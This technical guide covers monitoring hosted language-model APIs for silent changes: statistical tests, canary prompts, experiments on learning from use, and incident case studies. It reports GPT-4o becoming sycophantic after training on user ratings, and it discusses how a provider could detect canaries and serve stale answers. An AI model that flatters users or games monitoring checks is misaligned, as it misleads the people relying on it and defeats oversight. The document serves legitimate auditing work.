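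Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. Because of rounding, the log probabilities vary even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average them over several requests. The statistic is the average difference per token:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ | āᵢ − b̄ᵢ |

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the old sample, b̄ᵢ is its average in the new one, and n is the number of different tokens seen. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.52, −1.15 and −3.20, then S is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.09. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than the usual variation. Services return only the top few tokens, so when a token is missing from a reply, the researchers give it the lowest log probability in that reply.

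One letter is enough because training usually changes all of a model's weights, and so affects its response to almost any input. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models. Log probability tracking detected changes as small as one training step on one example, or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. Model Equality Testing detected removal only when about half of the weights were gone. Small LoRA updates were hard for every method to detect.

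At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year, and Model Equality Testing costs $146 a year. Both figures assume one answer per prompt per hour, so collecting the ten answers for one side of a comparison takes ten hours.

The method works only where providers return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of the 710 services that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring more output tokens. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. The method will miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers shorter.

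### The 189-endpoint study

Because the method is cheap, the same researchers could use it on a large scale. For more than four months in 2025, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider) run by 10 providers, and collected more than 1.7 million responses.

Every hour, they compared an endpoint's latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule misses small changes, but random variation is very unlikely to trigger it.

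They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at 7 providers. The table measures monitoring time in endpoint-years, so two endpoints monitored for six months each count as one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
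| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, partly because the sample contained more of them. But OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mostly serve closed models, also had a lower rate of change, with three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.1 per endpoint per year. An operator who chooses a public model for its stability should therefore run it on its own machines or monitor the host for changes. The monitoring found no changes at OpenAI. This doesn't conflict with the change Facchini found in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because most of the year between Facchini's two audits came after the monitoring ended.

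The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed any particular change, so the 37 remain suspected, and some may be trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, for example, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably means a superficial change to the tokenizer.

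### B3IT and nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, for services that hide log probabilities. B3IT uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

A tie is sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences between scores. With two possible tokens, the leading one has this probability, where g is the gap between the scores:

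P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

The table shows how P changes when an update widens the gap by 0.01, both if the tokens were tied before the update and if one already led by 1.

| Temperature | Tied before the update | One token led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% to 50.2% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% to 52.5% | 99.995% to 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% to 73.1% | No visible change |
| 0.001 | 50.0% to 99.995% | No visible change |

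At a temperature of 1, the update is almost undetectable whether or not the tokens were tied beforehand. At 0.001, it turns an even split into nearly unanimous answers, but only if the tokens were tied.

The general result compares the signal with the noise. If an update changes the gap by a small amount δ, P moves by about δ · P(1 − P)/T. The random variation in one answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the movement and dividing by the variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio for one answer:

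δ² · P(1 − P) / T²

If two tokens tie, P(1 − P) is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token leads, P(1 − P) shrinks roughly like e^(−g/T), faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a full vocabulary and almost any small change in the weights.

Exact ties between scores are common in practice, although they should almost never happen if scores can take any value. The researchers attribute the ties to rounding and to noise from serving. This noise therefore helps B3IT work, even though it makes comparing two single answers useless.

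To find border inputs, the operator sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. A prompt with two equally likely first tokens passes this check 75% of the time. On most of the services they tested, the researchers needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find a border input.

The operator then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later test takes three answers per input. The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares, averaged over the five inputs. If an input's baseline answers are split evenly between two tokens and its three new answers are identical, the distance for that input is 0.5. With an unchanged model, this happens one time in four for a single input, but only about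 one time in 1,000 for all five.

Hourly tests would cost about $2.20 a year at the same token prices. On altered copies of nine small models, B3IT performed almost as well as log probability tracking. Model Equality Testing did nearly as well but cost $67 a year.

In the field, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An operator who had missed the announcement could have found the change with 15 one-token requests a day.

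B3IT works best on models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues report in their ICML abstract that border inputs are easy to find for non-reasoning endpoints. In the full paper, they extend the search to some reasoning models by examining the first word of the reasoning, but this raised the share of endpoints with a border input only from 76% to 78%. This extension fails when the provider hides the reasoning, as Amazon did with two models. The 131 endpoints in that search were also cheap, so the result provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

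B3IT has two smaller drawbacks. A border input for one model is rarely one for another, so the operator has to search again after a real change. Services also behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, so the operator should use the same temperature for the baseline and every later test. Chauvin describes this difference as an unsolved mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

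### How many false alarms to expect

A p-value threshold of 0.01 is too loose for a test that runs all the time. Hourly tests on 189 endpoints make 189 × 24 = 4,536 tests a day. If nothing changes and 1% of tests give a false alarm, that is about 45 false alarms a day. In the 189-endpoint study, suspected changes appeared less than once every three days on average, so real changes would be hard to pick out among the false alarms.

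To set a p-value threshold, the operator divides the number of false alarms it can accept by the number of tests in the same period. Accepting one false alarm a month across 136,080 tests on 189 endpoints gives a threshold of about 0.000007. A permutation test comparing ten old answers with ten new ones cannot produce a p-value that low. There are only 184,756 ways to split 20 answers into two sets of ten, and swapping the two sets gives the same statistic, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 / 184,756, or about 0.00001. The operator therefore needs larger samples or a second test.

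Retesting after an alarm is usually better. If the operator repeats the test twice with new answers after every alarm, and accepts the alarm only when all three tests detect a change at the 1% threshold, the false-alarm rate falls to one in a million. Across all 189 endpoints, that means one false alarm every 220 days and about 45 extra tests a day. The calculation requires an accurate baseline, because one that is unrepresentative by chance would affect all three tests in the same way.

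Most operators have far fewer endpoints. Suppose a firm tests five evenly split canaries every day, with 20 answers each, which makes 1,825 tests a year. It could use one strict threshold, or a looser one that a second set of 20 answers has to confirm:

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting a change to a 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more of 20 on one side | 0.7 | 68% |
| 16 or more of 20 on one side, then 16 or more on the same side in a new set | 0.1 | 92% |

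The looser rule is better on both counts and requires about 22 repeat tests a year. It will still miss most small shifts. If a canary moves to a 70/30 split, the rule has a 6% chance of detecting it on any given day. The firm can catch these shifts by adding up each canary's answers over a week. The chance that 92 or more of the 140 answers fall on one side is about 0.03% if the split is still even and about 88% if it has moved to 70/30.

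Another solution is to let evidence build up from one test to the next. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which does this with e-values. An e-value works like the return on a fair bet that the model has changed. If it hasn't, each $1 staked returns $1 on average, whatever the earlier results were, so an operator who starts with $1 and stakes everything each time has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. The operator can therefore check as often as it likes and raise the alarm at $100. CUSUM, covered in the previous section, is an alternative for detecting gradual change.

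Each Stability Monitor check uses 800 short requests. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new serving software or lower numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, although nobody had changed the model itself. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model triggered an alarm. An operator can't establish a baseline for such a service and should probably look for another host.

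### Choosing the canaries

Border inputs and the letter "x" are good at revealing that something changed, but not whether the change matters. To judge that, an operator also needs canaries from its own work. A law firm might include contract clauses for the assistant to summarise and requests it should refuse.

If a model hides its reasoning, a canary for it must depend only on the final answer. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the counts serve as a fingerprint. With 50 answers to each of five such questions, the researchers could tell apart 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and it ranged from $0.003 to $0.048.

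The researchers designed the test to compare resellers with the model's official service. An operator could instead compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. The test can react to a new system prompt or setting even when the model is the same, which is useful for finding silent updates. But the researchers tested it on complete swaps between models, so it may miss a small update.

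A provider that recognised the canaries, such as the letter "x" arriving every hour, could keep answering them with the old model, or store the old answers and send them again. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because discovery would harm the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. An operator can make it harder still:

- Keep the questions private, and write them to resemble its ordinary requests.
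- Send them at random times from the same account as its real work.
- Replace some of them every month. With 50 questions, replacing ten a month means that each one serves for five months. New questions should run for a month before they count, so that they have a baseline.
- Hold ten more in reserve. The operator collects a baseline for these once, then sends them only every few months. If the reserve questions show a change and the regular ones don't, the provider may be treating the regular ones differently.

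Some services store answers for ordinary reasons, such as saving computation. If a canary whose answers used to vary suddenly gets 20 identical ones, the operator should rule out stored answers before concluding that the model has changed.

Canaries also often miss faults that affect few requests. The routing error at Anthropic initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each request had the same chance of going to the wrong server, a set of 20 canary requests would have missed the fault 85% of the time.

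### A monitoring schedule

A firm that relies on one remote model could use the following schedule, after checking that its contract allows the tests. The costs assume the same token prices as before and one-token answers to the border inputs.

| When | What the firm runs | What counts as an alarm | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relying on the model | At least 50 answers to each canary, spread over a full week because server load varies | None, since this is the baseline | Under $1 |
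| Every hour | One log probability request, if the service returns them | The latest 24 differ from the previous 24 by far more than they ever did in the baseline | $0.14 |
| Every day, at a random time | Five border inputs, 20 answers each | 16 of 20 on one side, confirmed by a new set | $0.60 |
| Every week | The week's border-input answers added together, and Model Equality Testing on 25 of the private questions | 92 of 140 on one side, or a p-value below 0.01 that a repeat test confirms | $8.50 |
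| Every month | New questions in place of the ten oldest | None until they have a baseline | Under $1 |
| Every three months | The reserve questions | A change that the regular questions missed | Under $1 |

If the model hides its reasoning, the firm can replace the border inputs with Miao and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and compare the counts with the baseline. If the model's weights are public, the firm can also rent a machine once or twice a year, run its own copy of the model, and use the rank-based test to compare the host's answers with the copy's.

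Staff time spent on alarms costs much more than the requests, so the firm should decide beforehand who will respond to an alarm. That person should save the answers and repeat the test the same day, before the provider changes the model again.

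## Working out why behaviour changed and what to do about it

An alarm from a canary set shows that the answers changed, but not why. The operator needs to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. Switching off learning will not repair a faulty server, and restoring an old model file will not undo an edit to the provider's system prompt.

### Five possible causes

| Cause | Example | Observation that separates it from the rest |
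|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Staff start sending scanned contracts instead of typed ones | Old inputs, sent again, still get the old answers |
| Serving fault | A router sends some requests to the wrong servers | The same request works on one attempt or host and fails on another |
| Changed setting | The provider lowers the default reasoning effort | The old answers return when the operator sets the old value or calls the model directly |
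| New weights | The provider points an alias at another model | Every account changes at about the same time, including new ones, even with all the settings fixed |
| Learning from use | An assistant stores notes about its user | Accounts with different histories answer differently, and a new account gives the old answers |

An operator can make most of these checks in an afternoon, starting with the easiest. It resends a sample of saved inputs, then repeats them through the provider's API with every setting fixed, then through another host that serves the same model, and finally from a new account.

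The checks can't always distinguish new weights from a changed setting on the provider's servers, because both can affect every account and every direct request. The operator then knows only that the provider changed something for everyone, and has to ask what it was. Learning from use can also produce new weights, as when Cursor retrained Composer on its users' sessions.

Serving faults are easy to mistake for something else because they come and go. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of its own servers, which then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers who used the same models through other companies' platforms were not affected. A compiler bug in the same weeks was harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

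The routing error described earlier was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. One customer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got good ones. From the outside, this looks just like an assistant that has learned something bad from one user.

### The paired-copy experiment

To find out whether a system learns from use, the operator can teach some copies and not others:

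1. Create ten pairs of identical copies. For installed software, these can be clones of one virtual machine. For a remote service, they are new accounts with the same plan, settings and region, each in its own browser profile.
2. Run the canary set on all 20 copies and save the answers.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which copy to teach.
4. For a week, feed that copy a pattern that nobody would produce by accident. For example, correct an assistant whenever it writes "invoice", and insist on "blue slip". Leave the other copy idle.
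5. Run the canary set again on both copies at the same time, in new sessions, and count how many answers changed in each. Some of the questions should give the assistant a reason to mention invoices, but none should contain the taught phrase.

The design follows *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), which set out how an outsider can test whether a website uses what it knows about a visitor. Two accounts are never quite identical; a provider may have put one in a trial of a new version, for example. The coin toss makes such a difference as likely to count against learning as for it.

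The pairs do not all have to run in the same week. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), which used simulated users to study Google's advertising, could run only ten of them at a time. It ran one group after another and made comparisons only within each group. A firm that did the same with an assistant and 50 canary questions might get these results:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
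|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, taught copy | 12 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 27 | 25 | 29 | 10 |
| Answers changed, idle copy | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 6 |

The provider updated its model while pairs 7 to 9 were running, so even their idle copies changed more than the taught copies in the other pairs. Comparing each taught copy only with the idle copy in its pair removes that effect, and the taught copy changed more in all ten pairs.

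If teaching had no effect, the taught copy would have a one-half chance of changing more in each pair, because a coin toss decided which copy was taught. The chance is lower if ties are possible and the firm counts them against learning. The chance that the taught copy changes more in all ten pairs is therefore at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Requiring all ten pairs to show more change in the taught copy will often miss weak learning. If the taught copy changes more in only 90% of pairs, all ten will show it just 35% of the time. Accepting nine or ten raises the chance of detection to 74%, and the chance of a false positive to about 1.1% (11 in 1,024). With 20 pairs and a rule of 16 or more, the firm would detect the learning 96% of the time, with a 0.6% chance of a false positive. The firm has to choose the rule before it sees the results.

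### Why one pair and a thousand questions will not do

Asking one pair of copies many more questions is not a substitute for testing more pairs. Suppose the taught copy changes 150 of 1,000 answers and the idle copy changes 60. A formula that treats each question as separate evidence would put the odds against chance at many millions to one, even though only one pair was tested.

But all 1,000 answers from one copy share the same account, trial group and possibly server, so they don't count as separate evidence about teaching. If 16% of accounts were stuck on faulty servers, the taught copy would be on a faulty server and its idle partner on a good one in 13% of pairs (0.16 × 0.84). About one time in eight, then, a single pair would suggest that the taught copy had learned even if it hadn't, however many questions the firm asked. Asking more questions would measure the difference between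 two copies more precisely, but the firm would need to test more pairs to tell whether teaching caused it.

The copies in a pair can also influence each other. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* compared a browser running alone with one running beside seven others, and in all four trials the lone browser received a wider variety of Google adverts. Many statistical tests assume that the copies don't affect each other, but the coin-toss calculation doesn't need that assumption, because if teaching has no effect at all, the result is the same whichever copy the coin picks.

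A taught copy has seen the pattern, but it has also been used much more than an idle one. Heavy use alone might change its behaviour, for instance by taking the account past a limit at which the provider switches it to a smaller model. The same paper illustrates this problem with a drug trial in which the scientist handles the treated mice more than the others. If the first experiment finds a difference, the firm should repeat it with new pairs and send the untaught copy the same number of ordinary messages. Any difference that remains comes from the pattern.

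A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, as with the comparison of files. The system may ignore this kind of pattern, or the provider may notice that the 20 accounts share one internet address and treat them all alike.

### The reset test

If the taught copies changed more, the operator next needs to find out where the learning is stored by erasing the learned state and running the canary set again. With installed software, the operator restores the old files, as in the inspection described earlier. With a remote service, the operator can only use the provider's command to clear the memory or history, and trust that it works.

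Resetting can itself change the answers, so the operator should reset only five of the ten taught copies, chosen at random, and compare them with the other five. There are 252 ways to choose five copies from ten, so if resetting made no difference, the probability that all five reset copies would move closer to their original answers than any of the others is 1 in 252. If the reset copies still use the taught phrase and their idle partners do not, the provider keeps something about the account that the reset command does not erase.

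The operator should save a readable copy of the memory before erasing it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their records under European data protection law. The researchers traced each of the 2,050 memory updates in those records to the message that triggered it, then searched the messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". They found an explicit request in only 84. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request, so an assistant may have stored memories even if the operator never asked it to.

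A list of memories may also be incomplete. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* found that visiting certain websites changed the adverts Google showed without changing the page where Google listed the user's interests.

### Learning that all accounts share

The paired experiment detects only learning that stays with one copy. If the provider pools what it learns from every account, the idle copies receive it too, so both copies in a pair change equally and the experiment shows no difference between them.

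To detect shared learning, the operator can plant something random and look for it later from an account that has never seen it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why the randomness is essential. If a model predicts the wording of a firm's newsletter suspiciously well, it may have learned from pages that quote the newsletter, or it may predict newsletters well in general. To rule out these explanations, someone would have to train the same model again without the newsletter, which no outsider can do.

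Drawing the code at random avoids the problem. Suppose the firm lists 1,000 codes, from Marlow-000 to Marlow-999, and draws Marlow-482. It uses that code repeatedly in the taught accounts and never uses the others. After the provider's next release, the firm opens a new account and measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 codes. If the model has never trained on the firm's data, each code is equally likely to have been the one drawn, so the probability that the drawn code ranks first is at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, the probability that it ranks in the top k of N codes is at most k/N.

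*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses a related test. It compares the log probabilities of many planted phrases with those of matched control phrases and converts the difference into a score. If the model did not train on the planted phrases, the score should exceed 2.326 only 1% of the time. By Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, the firm should draw the planted and control phrases at random from one list, so that only training can explain a difference between them.

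Both tests work best on services that return log probabilities. A provider can also train a model on the firm's accounts without the model memorising one rare code. Differential privacy, which Google uses for Gboard, is meant to prevent such memorising. Finding the code is therefore strong evidence of training, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the provider kept its promise.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

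Users of Claude Code complained for weeks in early 2026 that it had become worse, and their symptoms varied widely. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Began | Ended | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| A fault that discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
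| An instruction to be brief, added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The middle change was meant to save money and time. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because the deletions stopped the service from reusing stored computation.

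The instruction to be brief told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, it ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance on two models.

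None of this involved learning. The programming interface was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights were also unaffected. A customer could have found the lowered effort by sending the same task directly to the model at high effort and comparing the results. The bug would have been much harder to catch, because a canary set of single questions in new sessions never includes a session that has been idle for an hour. An operator whose staff leave long sessions open should add such a session to its canary set.

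Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments hid it, and finding the cause took more than a week. The dates may also explain why users' accounts conflicted. Two of the changes overlapped for 12 days, and from 11 to 15 April none of the three was active. A customer who tested in those five days could have concluded that other users' reports were mistaken.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

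The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had new weights, trained partly on feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

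Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user trial than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle.

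The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An outside investigator therefore had very little time. Anyone who started on Monday morning was testing the new weights with an edited prompt, a combination that had not existed when the complaints began, and by Wednesday the new weights were gone. A paired-copy experiment would have found nothing, because every ChatGPT user received the same model. A daily canary set could have dated the change, but only if it included questions that invite flattery, such as a request for an opinion on a bad business plan.

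### Harsher voters on Chatbot Arena

Complaints can also rise when nothing about the system has changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names.

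For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters became less willing to accept either answer, but when they did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the data as in January.

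Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. A change in who was voting doesn't explain it either, since the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Some of the fixed versions may have changed without notice, as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 apparently did in Facchini's audit, but the rise was larger, at 2.12 points a month, for pairs of models with public weights.

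The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The votes end in August 2024, and the records do not include the text of any answer. The researchers cannot tell whether voters expected more or read more carefully. They think better models probably raised people's standards, but anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data equally well.

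A company that tracked each model separately would have been badly misled, because 17 of the 18 fixed models with enough votes appeared to be getting significantly worse. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly trend in votes on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

An operator can use saved answers to make a similar correction. Suppose staff rejected 10% of an assistant's answers in March and 18% in September. The operator mixes 200 saved answers from March with 200 new answers to the same questions and asks staff to rate them all without seeing the dates. If staff now reject about 18% of both sets, their standards have risen. If they reject 10% of the old answers and 18% of the new ones, the assistant has probably become worse.

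Complaints are still worth collecting. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's tests missed the faults, and specific examples from users helped its engineers find them. A complaint is a good reason to run a test, and it is most useful when it includes the exact prompt, the answer and the time.

### Responding to a harmful change

No standard procedure exists for responding to these changes, so an operator will probably have to write its own. The US standards agency reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release and found repeated calls for more guidance, including on incidents (NIST, 2026).

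Suppose a faulty update moves the X-ray tool's threshold overnight from 0.54, the highest value its change control plan allows, to 0.60. The hospital notices nine days later.

To preserve the evidence, the hospital copies the program, model, threshold, settings and logs, and records their hashes, before anyone restarts, corrects or updates the tool. With a remote service, the operator saves the affected requests and answers and immediately runs its full canary set. The EU AI Act will impose a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems after a serious incident. Under Article 73, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

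**Limiting use.** The hospital stops using the tool to pick out urgent images, and radiologists read all X-rays in the order they arrive. The hospital also switches off the weekly adjustment so that the threshold stays fixed while people investigate. A fault in an office assistant may justify turning off only one feature.

The hospital rolls back by restoring the last approved version together with its learned state. With a remote service, the operator has to wait for the provider to roll back, which took OpenAI about a day. Meanwhile, the operator may be able to switch to another snapshot it has already tested. A temporary repair, such as OpenAI's edit to the system prompt, is also a change and belongs in the log.

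After restoring the tool, the hospital should check that it flags 180 of the 200 sick patients in the manufacturer's test set, as it did before with its threshold at 0.54. The hospital should also run the complete set of approval tests, because one repair can expose another fault. In December 2024, Anthropic worked around a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. In August 2025, it replaced the workaround with what it thought was a proper fix, which exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had hidden. Finally, the hospital should add a test for what the old tests missed, in this case a daily check that the threshold is within its limits.

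The review of affected decisions starts at the last test the system passed, because the change could have happened at any time after that. The logs can narrow down which decisions need review. If the X-ray tool processed 1,350 images in nine days and only its threshold changed, the scores are still correct, and only images that scored at least 0.54 but less than 0.60 had the wrong result. If the log contains 40 of these, radiologists need to look again at only those 40. A change in the weights would affect the scores too, so the hospital would have to run all 1,350 images through the restored version and review every image whose result differed.

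**Notify.** This has to start on the first day, alongside the other steps. The hospital tells the manufacturer, the radiologists and, once it knows who they are, the patients whose results were wrong. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately", which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced that draft along with a template for providers' reports to national authorities. Another law firm, Freshfields, lists the providers' deadlines:

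| Type of serious incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| An incident that resulted in a death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report before it is certain of the cause and send the rest later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the 2025 serving faults, shows how this can work. The company first posted that it was investigating, added another affected model on 12 September, reported ten minutes later that it had deployed repairs, and published its full explanation on 17 September. The hospital's first message could be equally short, covering what changed, when the tool last passed a test, which results are under review, and when the next message will come.
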